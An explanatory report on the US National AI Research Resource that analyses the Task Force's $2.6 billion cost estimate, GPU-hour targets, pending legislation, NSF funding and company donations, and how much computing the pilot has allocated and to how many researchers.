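# The US National AI Research Resource: its proposed cost and what the pilot has delivered

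## What the NAIRR is and how the $2.6 billion was calculated

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan for a shared national service that would give US researchers and students free access to computing, data and software for AI research, along with training and technical help. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a few technology companies own in quantity but most universities do not. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, to set up a task force in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force's 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, were to judge whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable and to draw up a roadmap for building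 it.

The NAIRR Task Force first met in July 2021 and published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It found a NAIRR both feasible and advisable and put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. According to NSF, the Task Force dissolved that April because the law gave it only 90 days beyond its final report. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, which it did in January 2024 using existing federal machines and company donations. In *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, a set of NSF slides from April 2024, Antypas described the $2.6 billion as only an estimate, with nothing yet appropriated towards it.

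Under the Task Force's plan, separate organisations such as university supercomputing centres and cloud companies would supply the NAIRR's computing, data and training. The Task Force wanted at least 18 of these "resource providers" at full scale. A non-governmental operating entity would run a common portal, handle applications and support users. A majority of the Task Force wanted NSF to fund and oversee this entity. NSF created a coordinating body of roughly this kind only in September 2026, when it chose UC San Diego and UT Austin to run one jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

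### Units of computing

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU available for one hour. Supercomputing centres more often count in node-hours. A node is a single computer inside a larger machine and may hold one, four or eight GPUs, so a node-hour count is of little use without the number of GPUs per node. The Task Force set its targets in hours on "quad-GPU" nodes, which hold four GPUs, so each node-hour is four GPU-hours.

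An hour on an older chip also provides less computing than an hour on a newer one. Nvidia rates its V100, from 2017, at about 125 trillion operations per second in the half-precision arithmetic common in AI training. The A100, from 2020, reaches 312 trillion and the H100, from 2022, about 990 trillion. Analysts therefore convert a mix of hardware into A100-equivalents or H100-equivalents, the number of A100s or H100s with the same combined speed. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the machines open to the pilot at roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. Those machines held about 29,000 GPUs, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised AI systems, with a combined speed of 3.77 billion billion operations per second. CSET's figure implies about 750 trillion operations per second for each H100, which is the rating of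 the slower plug-in version. With the faster version, which large training clusters use, the same machines equal about 3,800 H100s.

The total also doesn't determine what people can do with the computing. The NAIRR Task Force distinguished capacity, the ability to support many users, from capability, the ability to train the most demanding models. A thousand four-GPU nodes spread over 20 campuses can serve thousands of students but cannot practically train one very large model, because the chips in such a run constantly exchange results and need a fast network inside a single machine. For capability, the Task Force wanted at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

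### The budget line by line

The NAIRR Task Force divided the money three ways:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375M | $375M | $2,250M |
| Operating entity | $70M | $60M | $370M |
| Outside evaluation | $5M | $5M | $30M |
| Total | $450M | $440M | $2,650M |

The budget lines add up to $2.65 billion, which the Task Force rounded down to $2.6 billion. Its draft bill would have authorised $440 million a year for six years, or $2.64 billion.

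The $375 million a year would pay for equipment. Every two years, the government would commit $750 million to a new cohort of resource providers, each of which would serve for up to six years. From the third cohort onwards, three cohorts would run at once, with each new one replacing the oldest. The Task Force wanted at least six awards in each cohort and capped any single award at $200 million. If three awards reached the cap, $150 million would remain for the others.

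Of a $200 million award, $90 million would buy the machine and $110 million would run it for six years. This split follows from a rule of thumb that a year's operation should cost no more than 20 percent of the purchase price. At that limit, six years of operation cost 120 percent of the purchase price, so the purchase takes about 45 percent of the award. The same split would leave only about $1 billion of the full $2.25 billion for equipment. The rest would pay for staff, electricity and maintenance, some of it after the six-year budget ends, because a cohort chosen in year 5 would still be working in year 10.

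The operating entity's $60 million a year consists of $15 million each for user training and support, for technical development, and for governance and other costs, plus $10 million for the portal and $5 million for organising data. Startup costs add $10 million in the first year. The Task Force justified the annual budget with another 20 percent rule, that coordinating a complex system costs about a fifth as much each year as the resources in it. A fifth of $375 million would be $75 million, somewhat more than the amount budgeted.

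### The costing method and its assumptions

The NAIRR Task Force based the provider budget on what one agency, which it did not name, had spent on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. It raised that figure to just over $1 billion to cover demand that the agency's machines could not meet, citing oversubscription of "about 125 percent". That phrase could mean that requests were 1.25 times the supply or 2.25 times, so the agency's actual spending was either about $800 million or about $450 million.

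That computing would have served about 19,000 users on 2,300 projects, which together held about $6 billion in federal research funding. Its estimated cost works out to $53 million per 1,000 users, or $169 million per $1 billion of research funding. Both ratios use the same cost estimate, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake in the agency's spending or in the allowance for excess demand.

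The Task Force did not publish a formula for getting from these ratios to $2.25 billion. It wrote that it took the ratios into account, added estimates for data, software and training, and assumed that the AI community would keep growing fast. At $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people, but the plan's full-scale target is 150,000. For that many people, the provider budget comes to $2,500 per person per year. The historical figure is about $8,800, if every user stayed for all six years. Cheaper computing since 2016 and a large share of students with light needs could explain much of the gap, but the Task Force did not give this reasoning.

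The estimate's first stated assumption is that every federally funded AI researcher in the target groups would use the NAIRR to some extent. How many people that means depends heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. An analysis for the Task Force found 404,858 people at US institutions with at least one AI-related publication between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 with at least five. The target of 150,000 is about ten times the smaller count and little more than a third of the larger, and neither count isolates people with federal grants. Assuming full participation probably makes the estimate too high, because researchers at well-equipped universities can use their own clusters.

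The Task Force also assumed that a NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of advanced computing, which probably errs in the other direction, by setting the need too low. NERSC's *NUG Metrics 2022* (2022), user statistics from the Department of Energy's supercomputing centre in Berkeley, recorded 5 million GPU node-hours and 1,672 users that year on its machine Perlmutter, whose GPU nodes also hold four chips each. That is about 3,000 node-hours a person, compared with 1,000 in the NAIRR targets, and jobs equal to 81 days of work were still waiting.

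Finally, the budget is in 2022 dollars and assumes no inflation or fall in GPU prices. Inflation would raise the cost of later cohorts, but a dollar spent on chips in year 5 should buy more computing than one spent in year 1. The same budget could therefore deliver more work than the Task Force counted. The targets do not reflect this gain because they count an hour on a new GPU the same as an hour on an old one.

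### From node-hours to GPUs

For its first working version the NAIRR Task Force set a goal of 48–60 million hours on quad-GPU nodes, enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. A thousand node-hours is one four-GPU computer running day and night for six weeks. At full scale the goal rises to 140–180 million hours, for 150,000 people. Multiplying by four gives GPU-hours, and dividing those by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of GPUs that would have to run without a break:

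| | Initial service | Full scale |
|---|---|---|
| People served | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Quad-GPU node-hours | 48–60 million | 140–180 million |
| GPU-hours | 192–240 million | 560–720 million |
| GPUs running all year | 22,000–27,000 | 64,000–82,000 |

These hours appear to be annual. The Task Force did not specify a period for them, but in the same passage it counted the large projects they would support "per year". If the hours were six-year totals, the full-scale figure would fall to between 11,000 and 14,000 GPUs. If they are annual, the requirement is somewhat higher than the table shows, because machines stop for repairs and are never fully booked.

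The plan is less clear about when the NAIRR would reach full scale than about how large it would be. One passage puts the tripled capacity near the end of year 2, and another puts steady operation in year 4. The purchasing schedule suggests an even later date, because if each cohort supplies a third of the capacity and a new one starts every two years, the final third cannot arrive before year 5.

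The budget and targets imply a price of $0.52–0.67 per GPU-hour at full scale, based on $375 million a year for 560–720 million GPU-hours. The first cohort alone, at $125 million for each year of its life, works out to $0.52–0.65. Some of the provider money was for data and training, so the Task Force must have expected computing to cost less than this. Such a price is plausible for machines that a university centre owns and keeps busy for six years. Commercial clouds charged several times as much for a current GPU in 2022, so buying hours from them at ordinary rates would have made the targets harder to meet.

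### Which GPU the targets assume

The NAIRR Task Force did not specify a chip in its targets, but it described a second way to use the initial capacity, from which one can work out the GPU speed it assumed. Instead of serving 50,000 people, the system could serve 25,000 and also let up to 40 teams a year work on problems at the scale of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

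Halving the number of ordinary users frees 25 million node-hours, enough to give each of 40 teams 625,000 node-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours. OpenAI reports that training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Completing that training in 2.5 million GPU-hours would require each GPU to sustain about 35 trillion operations per second. The required rate is 38 trillion at the low end of the target range and 25 trillion at the high end.

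No chip sustains its rated speed, and large training runs typically reach between a quarter and a half of it. Thirty-five trillion operations per second is 28 percent of the V100's rating, 11 percent of the A100's and under 4 percent of the H100's. The V100 fits best, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, but hardly anyone planning purchases for 2023 would have chosen a chip from 2017. On A100s at 40 percent of their rating, 2.5 million GPU-hours would cover three or four complete GPT-3 runs, a sensible allowance for a research project with trials and repeats. The A100 therefore seems the likelier assumption, with the V100 as the lower bound. The full-scale NAIRR is equivalent to about 20,000–26,000 H100s if its hours are A100 hours, and 8,000–10,000 if they are V100 hours.

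The capability goal of a trillion parameters is harder to convert into an amount of computing, which also depends on how much text the model is trained on. A common approximation puts training at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A trillion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the equipment price the budget implies, roughly $12,000–16,000 per GPU with its share of the surrounding machine, the $90 million purchase in a maximum award would buy about 5,700–7,300 GPUs. That many A100s could train the model in about four weeks. But DeepMind researchers had shown in 2022 that models make the best use of computing at around 20 tokens per parameter, and training a trillion-parameter model that way would occupy the same machine for four to five years. The largest award the Task Force allowed could therefore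 meet its capability goal with the training practices of 2020, but not with those current when it wrote.

### The pilot as a stopgap

Even on the NAIRR Task Force's timetable, researchers might have waited 21 months for a first service, so the Task Force added the option of a pilot to run while the full system was being built. The office overseeing the NAIRR would pay existing computing centres and data services a supplement to take on AI researchers, starting by the beginning of year 1, and would invite applications from the whole field. The Task Force gave the pilot no line in the six-year budget and set no targets for computing or users. The pilot was to ramp down in year 2, once the full NAIRR was running, and pass on what its managers had learned. When NSF launched its pilot in January 2024, Congress had not funded the full NAIRR that was meant to replace it.

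## What the government has paid and what companies have given

NSF has paid for its part of the NAIRR pilot from its general budget, and companies have also made donations. The dollar figures quoted for the NAIRR refer to five different things. An authorisation is a law that creates a programme or permits spending on it, without providing any money. A budget request is the sum that the president asks Congress to provide, and an appropriation is the law that provides money. An award commits part of an agency's appropriation to a particular university or project, often over several years. An in-kind contribution is a gift of computing time, credits, software or staff help instead of cash. Adding these figures together can count the same dollar three times, as a request, an appropriation and an award, and can include dollars that Congress never provided.

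The table gives the known NAIRR figures for each federal fiscal year (FY), which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. "Unknown" means that a figure is missing, not that it is zero.

| | Authorised | Requested | Appropriated | Awarded by NSF from its general budget | Given in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About $51M pledged by three companies; full total unknown |
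| FY2025 | Nothing | $30M | Unknown | Unknown | 26–28 partners; total unknown |
| FY2026 | Nothing | No sum stated | Unknown | $35M over five years for the Operations Center; other awards unknown | More than 25 partners; total unknown |
| FY2027 | Nothing by September 2026 | No sum stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The awards are hard to total because much of the pilot runs on supercomputers and support services that NSF also funds for other research. A few awards are for the pilot alone. One of these, NSF's *Bringing Together the NAIRR Pilot Community*, provided $1.82 million from the agency's main research account for the pilot's March 2026 annual meeting.

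### The bills in Congress

The main bill to establish the NAIRR is the CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence). The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the House in March 2025 as H.R. 2385, and the committee approved an amended version by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no later action.

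Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version, S. 4441, in April 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026), contains no sum of money, and neither does the House committee's summary of its own version. The NAIRR Task Force's draft bill would have authorised $440 million a year. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the Senate version became law, NSF would have a legal duty to run the NAIRR but no new money for it.

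S. 4441 would give NSF one year to establish the NAIRR under a program management office within its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which already runs the pilot. The new office would draw up a budget and accept in-kind contributions, and could delegate operations to outside organisations through a competition. Most of this would put existing practice into law. The House bill as introduced (U.S. Congress, 2025) was closer to the Task Force's design, with a steering subcommittee to approve the operating plan and a separate operating entity that NSF would choose through bids.

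The Senate bill would also allow NSF to charge some users. The program management office could keep the fees and spend them without a further appropriation. It would have to offer a free tier, but the size of that tier would depend on "available funds and anticipated costs and demand". If Congress passed the bill without an appropriation, fees and company gifts would be the most obvious ways for the NAIRR to grow.

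Another possible route is a much broader AI bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 discussion draft, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on the NAIRR and another on "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, which ties the NAIRR to a far more disputed question.

### The NAIRR in NSF's budget requests

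NSF's budget request for FY2025 included $30 million for the NAIRR, to fund the pilot's second year, according to the U.S. government's budget for that year. That is about 7 percent of the $450 million in the Task Force's plan for year 1. NSF's requests for FY2026 and FY2027 have no separate figure for the NAIRR.

NSF's request for its computing directorate, *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, would have raised the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure's budget from $249 million in FY2023 to $279 million in FY2025, and the $30 million accounts for the entire increase. The office apparently never received it, since slides from NSF (2026) put its actual FY2025 funding at $249 million, across about 380 award actions. Any money the office spent on the pilot that year therefore came from a flat budget that also had to cover its other work.

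NSF's FY2026 request included no figure for the NAIRR. Its AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed spending $655 million on AI across the agency and continuing the pilot. In the same request, NSF listed the NAIRR among the computing directorate's key investments while proposing to cut that directorate's budget from $989 million in FY2024 to $346 million.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) repeats the earlier totals for AI and for the computing directorate. NSF now wants to move the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", a more ambitious aim than before, but the request again gives no sum for it. The Task Force's plan called for $440 million a year, more than the $346 million requested for the whole directorate. Infrastructure would be cut less than the directorate's other work, falling 29 percent from FY2025, to $96 million, while research would fall 68 percent.

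Congress can depart from these requests. For FY2026 it enacted $8.75 billion for NSF after the administration asked for about $3.9 billion. For FY2027 the administration asked for about $4 billion in discretionary funds, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. A NAIRR costing $440 million a year would take 5 percent of the budget enacted for FY2026 and 11 percent of the discretionary request for FY2027.

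The larger FY2026 budget does not show how much the NAIRR received. About $8.1 billion of it went into a single research account, which NSF divides among its directorates. When NSF published its FY2027 request in April 2026, halfway through FY2026, it still listed that year's amounts for AI and for the computing directorate as "TBD".

### The Operations Center award

The clearest federal commitment to the NAIRR so far is the Operations Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that NSF had awarded UC San Diego $35 million over five years to run the center with UT Austin. Congress did not provide extra money for it. A year earlier, FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that, according to an NSF spokesperson, the money would come from normal appropriations.

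None of the $35 million will buy computing for researchers. The rules in the call for proposals, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), exclude three kinds of spending:

- research projects of the center's own;
- buying or running the hardware that researchers use for their projects;
- competitions to select and fund new resources for the NAIRR.

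The center will instead build a single national portal, support and train users, connect data and software, and coordinate the organisations that supply resources. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. Funding in the meantime depends on performance, NSF's priorities and the money available.

The award averages $7 million a year, about 12 percent of the $60 million a year that the Task Force planned for its operating entity. The award is less than the $10 million a year planned for the portal alone, although the center has duties in nearly every area the $60 million was meant to cover.

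A smaller NAIRR needs less coordination, so some of this gap is reasonable. The Task Force's rule was that coordination costs about a fifth as much as the resources. By that rule, $7 million would suit a system with $35 million of resources a year, less than a tenth of the planned $375 million. Operations today also cost more than the $7 million, because separately funded teams still run much of the pilot. The center's early tasks include planning how to take over their work. The administration wanted a small organisation from the start. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" operations capability.

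### Related programmes

NSF has announced other programmes that overlap with the NAIRR's purpose, and counting them would raise the total considerably. The biggest is the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, which NSF describes as a $100 million initiative to expand access to computing, data and other AI resources. The funding notice, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (NSF, 2026), remains open until November 2027 and does not require applicants to contribute their own money. In July 2026 NSF also announced $83 million for research data systems. One of those awards will fund a network linking data repositories and computing resources, including the NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026), a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

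In its announcement of the Operations Center, NSF treats both as separate programmes that the center will coordinate with. The hubs' money also comes through different parts of the agency. Their funding notice lists the education and technology directorates, while the Operations Center belongs to the computing directorate.

The hubs should therefore stay out of the NAIRR total for now. The Task Force costed a national service, and a hub that served only its own state or region would not be one, even if it bought the same chips. If a hub opened part of its capacity to applicants nationwide through the NAIRR portal, it would make sense to count that part. The case for counting the data awards is somewhat stronger, because the Task Force's provider budget included data services, but only some of the $83 million is for connections to the NAIRR. Even counted in full, the hubs, the data systems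 and the Operations Center would come to $218 million, about 8 percent of the Task Force's $2.65 billion.

### The value of the company contributions

At the pilot's launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software over two years, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million in access to its models, most of it for research on AI safety and the social effects of AI. The cloud company Voltage Park joined later, contributing what NSF described as high-performance cloud computing and expert support. Other partners have given datasets, AI models, licensed software and classroom tools.

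The three launch pledges with dollar values total about $51 million, but they are not equivalent to $51 million in cash. Companies generally value such gifts at the price a customer would pay. If a cloud company charges $4 an hour for an H100 chip and donates a million hours, the gift is worth $4 million at list price. If the chips would otherwise have sat idle, the company's extra cost is mostly electricity, around $100,000. If paying customers were waiting for them, the company gives up close to $4 million in revenue. The cost to the donor can therefore range from a few percent of the stated value to nearly all of it.

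With $4 million in cash, a government buyer could negotiate a discount or pay a university to run its own machine. At the $0.52–0.67 per GPU-hour implied by the Task Force's budget, that would buy 6–8 million hours. That price was probably for the older A100, which is about a third as fast as the H100, so the cash would buy roughly twice as much computing as the gift. The advantage would shrink if the machine stood idle for part of its life or if the Task Force's price was too low.

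List prices are an even poorer guide to the cost of software, because one more licence costs its maker almost nothing. Credits also have value only if researchers use them before they expire, and only for products the donor allows, so a pledge is best read as an upper limit on what researchers receive.

There is also no guarantee that new pledges will replace these. NSF planned the pilot to last two years, and Nvidia's original pledge covered the same period, which ended in January 2026. The number of partners has held fairly steady. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 26 industry and non-profit partners in April 2025. NSF counted 28 in September 2025 and more than 25 a year later. These counts do not show whether the value of the gifts also held steady, because a company that gives $20 million in computing counts the same as one that gives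 a few software licences.

### Dependence on vendors

The pilot gets part of its resources from some of the largest AI companies, though supporters often present the NAIRR as a counterweight to them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported Obernolte's concern that advanced research will happen only inside large companies. Senator Cory Booker argued that the NAIRR would keep a few large companies from being the only ones to shape AI research (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). In 2021, while the Task Force was still at work, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of the technology industry, argued that a NAIRR built on commercial infrastructure would strengthen the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce.

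The companies could influence research in several ways. Antypas described the partnership as based on "voluntary in-kind contributions", so a donor can reduce its gift or leave when its pledge ends. Donors can also choose which research to support, as OpenAI did when it reserved most of its credits for particular subjects. A student who learns on one company's cloud may keep using it, and a laboratory that writes its software for that cloud would find it harder to switch. The conflict of interest is greatest when researchers study the companies themselves. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supports the Senate bill partly because scientists need to evaluate AI models independently. That is harder when a model's developer also provides the access needed to test it.

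NSF says it works with companies because they have tools that universities could not otherwise obtain, and because these tools change quickly. A public supercomputer takes years to plan and buy, but a company can offer access to a new chip or model within weeks. Speed mattered in 2024 because NSF had 90 days to launch the pilot, with no appropriation for it. NSF modelled the launch on a public-private consortium that had pooled supercomputers for COVID-19 research. Antypas has called the contributions of companies and other agencies "critical" in demonstrating what the NAIRR could do.

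This is a strong argument for using gifts to start the pilot, but a weaker one for relying on them permanently. A fully funded NAIRR would still need the companies, because it would buy chips from Nvidia and probably rent some cloud capacity. But paying them would give NSF a contract that a supplier could not simply let lapse, a choice between competing bids and control over who uses the computing. The House committee has taken one step against lock-in by adopting an amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee that would require NAIRR resources to work with one another. That would make it easier for researchers to move if a donor left, but the Operations Center's rules would still prevent it from buying replacement computing for them.

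## How much computing the pilot has allocated, and to how many people

Figures for the pilot's computing can refer to capacity, allocated time or used time. Capacity is the most that a machine or donation could supply, though a large machine may add little to the pilot if other researchers already use most of its time. Allocated time is the part that the pilot has granted to projects. Used time is what those projects have run, which can be much less than the grant if a team starts late or its software fails.

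### How a project gets computing time

Researchers apply through the pilot's website with a proposal of up to three pages. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the main conditions: the work must involve AI, and the team must be in the US, use its allocated time within 12 months and make its results openly available. The pilot gives no research money, so applicants need their own funding, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

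The standard research track has no upper limit on the computing a team can request. The classroom track is for university courses and short training programmes, whose instructors estimate how much each student will need. In one sample application, 150 students each use at least half of an A100 for 20 hours, or 3,000 hours in all. A newer start-up track gives a team one resource for up to three months so it can test its software and work out how much time to request later. Another track is for close collaboration with particular companies.

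At least two reviewers read each research proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and it can grant less time than a team requested or move the team to a different machine. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. Start-up requests get an answer within two weeks.

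*Resources and Funding Opportunities for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026), an NSF slide deck from January 2026, declared the pilot complete. But the pilot continued, and that June *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) described the same tracks and monthly review.

### The capacity figure of 3.77 exaFLOPS

The pilot's combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) is an estimate by CSET, not NSF. CSET calculated it from the hardware specifications of the six computing resources available in April 2024, using half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, which take longer to process. Summit, a Department of Energy machine that supplied 87.5 percent of the total, counts for about 3.3 exaFLOPS in CSET's estimate but is usually rated at 0.2.

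The estimate also counts whole machines and assumes that every chip runs at full speed, which is more computing than the pilot ever had. The pilot could use only part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and many of the machines were already near capacity with other research.

Most of this capacity soon disappeared because the Department of Energy planned to retire Summit in October 2024. Without Summit, the original resources had a combined speed of about 0.47 exaFLOPS. Newer machines have since made up part of the loss. The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 had about 3,500 GPUs, of which 1,360 were H100s or closely related models. The combined speed of all these GPUs at half precision is about 1.8 exaFLOPS, equal to 5,700 A100s. These figures again count whole machines, most of which also serve researchers outside the pilot.

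### Time allocated and time used

CSET also added up the time on the pilot's list of current projects in June 2024. The total was 3.3 million hours, but it is hard to interpret by itself because it mixes GPU-hours with node-hours. CSET could identify the machine and convert the time into arithmetic operations for all but 750,000 of the hours. The converted hours came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, which would take an A100 GPU 2.8 million hours. The pilot's early allocations were therefore 1.2–1.5 percent of the Task Force's goal for its first working version, which was 192–240 million GPU-hours a year. Counting the other 750,000 hours as A100 hours would raise the share to 1.5–1.9 percent.

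Individual allocations vary greatly in size. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on Lonestar6 in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across the nation*. If those are GPU-hours, they would run one GPU continuously for about seven months. If they are node-hours, he received three times as much GPU time, because Lonestar6's A100 nodes have three GPUs each.

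A project at Iowa State University needs far more computing. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, its researchers are training a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases, using more than 134 million images paired with text. They have worked on the Frontera supercomputer in Texas and on Nvidia's cloud, but NSF does not give the number of hours. Summit's entry rule gives a better idea of the largest scale, because projects had to need at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs. One hour at that size takes more GPU time than Baker's whole allocation, if his hours are GPU-hours.

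There is much less evidence on use. Apon reported that a Carnegie Mellon team had used two-thirds of its time on Bridges-2, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, to train software that estimates an injured person's heart rate without physical contact. The team then requested more time. In April 2025 Antypas said that 80 percent of partner resources were in use. That figure is the share of partners' offers that had attracted users, so a cloud service with one small project could count as in use even if most of its hours went unused.

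### The pilot's yearly computing compared with the target

The pilot has gained a good deal of hardware since CSET's count. Johnson's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that NSF paid for 208 GH200 and 64 H200 chips, both in the same generation as the H100, for Delta and its newer companion DeltaAI. The two machines now provide 2.6 million A100-equivalent hours a year for pilot projects. The new chips alone could supply about 7.6 million if they ran all year at their rated speed, so either the pilot gets only part of their time or the operators convert to A100-equivalent hours more cautiously.

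NSF also paid for H100s at three other centres. San Diego received $5.3 million for 136 of them, plus storage and two years of operation. That is about $2.20 per H100-hour, or $0.70 per A100-equivalent hour, just above the $0.52–0.67 per GPU-hour in the Task Force's plan. The cost per hour will fall if the machine runs longer than two years.

Among the companies, Voltage Park has made the clearest offer of computing time. NSF announced that the company was offering one million H100 hours, enough to run 114 chips for a year and equivalent to 3.2 million A100 hours. These hours were offered, not allocated, and NSF did not say how long researchers have to use them.

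The estimate below combines these amounts with the January 2026 list of machines. In the lower case, the pilot gets 10 percent of each machine except Delta and DeltaAI, and nothing from companies. In the upper case, it gets all the H100s added at San Diego, Pittsburgh and Purdue, 15 percent of the other machines, and every gift of clear size. The 10–15 percent range is based on Delta and DeltaAI, where 2.6 million hours is about that share of what the machines could supply in a year.

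| A100-equivalent hours a year | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Delta and DeltaAI | 2.6M | 2.6M |
| 296 H100s added at three other centres | 0.8M | 8.2M |
| Other federally supported GPUs | 2.4M | 3.6M |
| Voltage Park, if used within a year | 0 | 3.2M |
| Nvidia and Microsoft cloud credits | 0 | 5.5M |
| Total | 5.8M | 23.1M |

The last row before the total assumes that researchers spend $44 million in credits over two years at $4 per A100-hour. This probably overstates the computing they received, because Nvidia's cloud offer was paused by January 2026 and some researchers will have spent Microsoft credits on other services.

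The pilot's supply is therefore between 2 and 12 percent of the Task Force's initial goal, and between 1 and 4 percent of its full-scale goal of 560–720 million GPU-hours. These shares assume that the Task Force meant hours on A100s. If it meant the slower V100, the shares would be about two and a half times as large, or 6–30 percent of the initial goal. The shares would be smaller if an hour on any GPU counted the same, as it does in the Task Force's own method, because most of the pilot's speed now comes from the faster H100s.

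Even if the pilot had every hour on every listed GPU, it would meet only 21–30 percent of the initial goal. The machines could supply about 50 million A100-equivalent hours a year, or 58 million if the list omits the new chips at Delta and DeltaAI.

The estimate leaves out specialised AI chips, ordinary processors and credits for using companies' models. The most important omission is an offer from the chip company Cerebras, which NSF describes as up to four exaFLOPS of computing. A machine of that speed could supply 112 million A100-equivalent hours in a year, more than everything else combined. But the offer does not specify a number of hours, and by January 2026 the only Cerebras product on the pilot's list of company training hardware was the CS-2, an individual system, so crediting the pilot with a full year at that speed would be a mistake.

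The estimate also excludes NSF's next large supercomputer, at UT Austin. According to Apon's slides, it will have 2,000 nodes with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and start full production in early 2027. How much it adds to the NAIRR will depend on the share NSF sets aside.

### Requests and approvals

Researchers have asked for far more computing than the pilot can supply. By February 2025 they had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to *One Year In*, an account of the pilot's first annual meeting by OpenMined, a non-profit partner that makes privacy software. That is 4–17 times the yearly supply estimated above, though the total requested doesn't distinguish between types of GPU. This many requests would be expected if computing were scarce, so they are weak evidence for OpenMined's view that computing was available and access to data was the real obstacle.

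The total requested may overstate what researchers need. Requests have no upper limit, so a team that expects the committee to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs. But reviewers check the calculations, and applicants have to justify their numbers, preferably with tests on similar machines.

The approval rate appears to have risen after the first round. The opening call drew more than 150 requests, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* (Antypas, 2024). *National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center Resources* (Dillon, 2024) reported the first 35 projects that May, fewer than a quarter of the requests. By April 2025, Antypas counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, an approval rate of at most 58 percent. Some of the other requests were probably still under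 review, so the final rate may be higher.

A project counts as approved even if it receives a fraction of the computing time requested, so the approval rate can rise while much of the demand goes unmet. The average request was for about 160,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 18 GPUs for a year. A few very large requests probably pull that average up. In a list of lessons from the first year, Antypas suggests that the largest projects may need consortia, in which several providers or teams would presumably pool resources.

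### People served

The published counts are all running totals since January 2024, but they use different units. In September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects, and Mann Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, counted about 900 research teams and educators.

| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 projects | Dillon |
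| February 2025 | Over 250 research projects and 22 classroom awards | OpenMined |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | Antypas |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams | NSF |
| January 2026 | Over 620 projects and 61 classrooms | Apon |
| March 2026 | Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Mann Bruch |

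Adding up projects, teams, researchers and students would count some people twice and miss others. One team can hold a start-up project and then a research project. One project can involve a professor and ten graduate students, some of whom may also have taken a NAIRR course. An educator counts as one person but may teach a large class, such as a UC Berkeley course that had 122 students.

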